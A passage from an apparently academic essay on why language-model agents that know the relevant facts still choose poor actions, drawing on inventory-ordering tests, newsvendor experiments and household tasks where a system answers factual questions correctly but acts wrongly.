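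This doesn't violate the instrumental principle, because the importer has several ways to deal with a congested port, and doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest. The agent is more like Anscombe's man over sixty, who can reasonably decline to eat the tripe, than like the guest on the windowsill.

The models may also have had too little information. An agent can name the problem by writing only that the port is congested, but the choice between flying and waiting depends on how long the congestion will last. The Bayesian policy uses the fact that a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested for another week, up to a limit of eight weeks. The agents' prompt doesn't include these figures, so an agent with a skill below 1 may have chosen badly or lacked the probabilities it needed to choose well. The missing figures don't excuse scores below zero, because the fixed rule doesn't use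 them either.

Li and colleagues give a formal condition for when a set of facts settles a decision. The facts settle it only if the same action is right in every situation that fits them. "The port is congested" does not meet this condition, because it fits both a full warehouse and an empty one. In the bandit test, by contrast, the UCB scores determine which button to press.

Agents seem to do better when the evidence determines what to do. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must first establish that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. The agents often stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly, though they didn't have to decide whether the refund was worth its cost.

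Giving a model the rule for choosing may not be enough, though. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested three older models on the one-period ordering problem and found that the models' orders were still biased even when the prompt contained the formula for the best order. They attribute the bias to the models' architecture, but a model can also miscalculate even with the right formula.

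Li and colleagues built tasks that pass their own test, in which four yes-or-no facts and a numbered list of rules determine the action. JEV, a fast system that can't reason in writing, answered nearly all the questions about these facts correctly. It always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts, but did so 79% of the time when given the full history. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97%. So JEV could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when it had to do both at once.

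In their household tasks, they also asked JEV what it should do next, so these tasks fit the knowing-doing gap better than the inventory runs do. In 37% of its wrong decisions, JEV had answered every factual question correctly and named the right next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to the microwave. It then chose an action that didn't serve that sub-goal. But it answered each question separately, so it may not have worked out the sub-goal when it was choosing the action.
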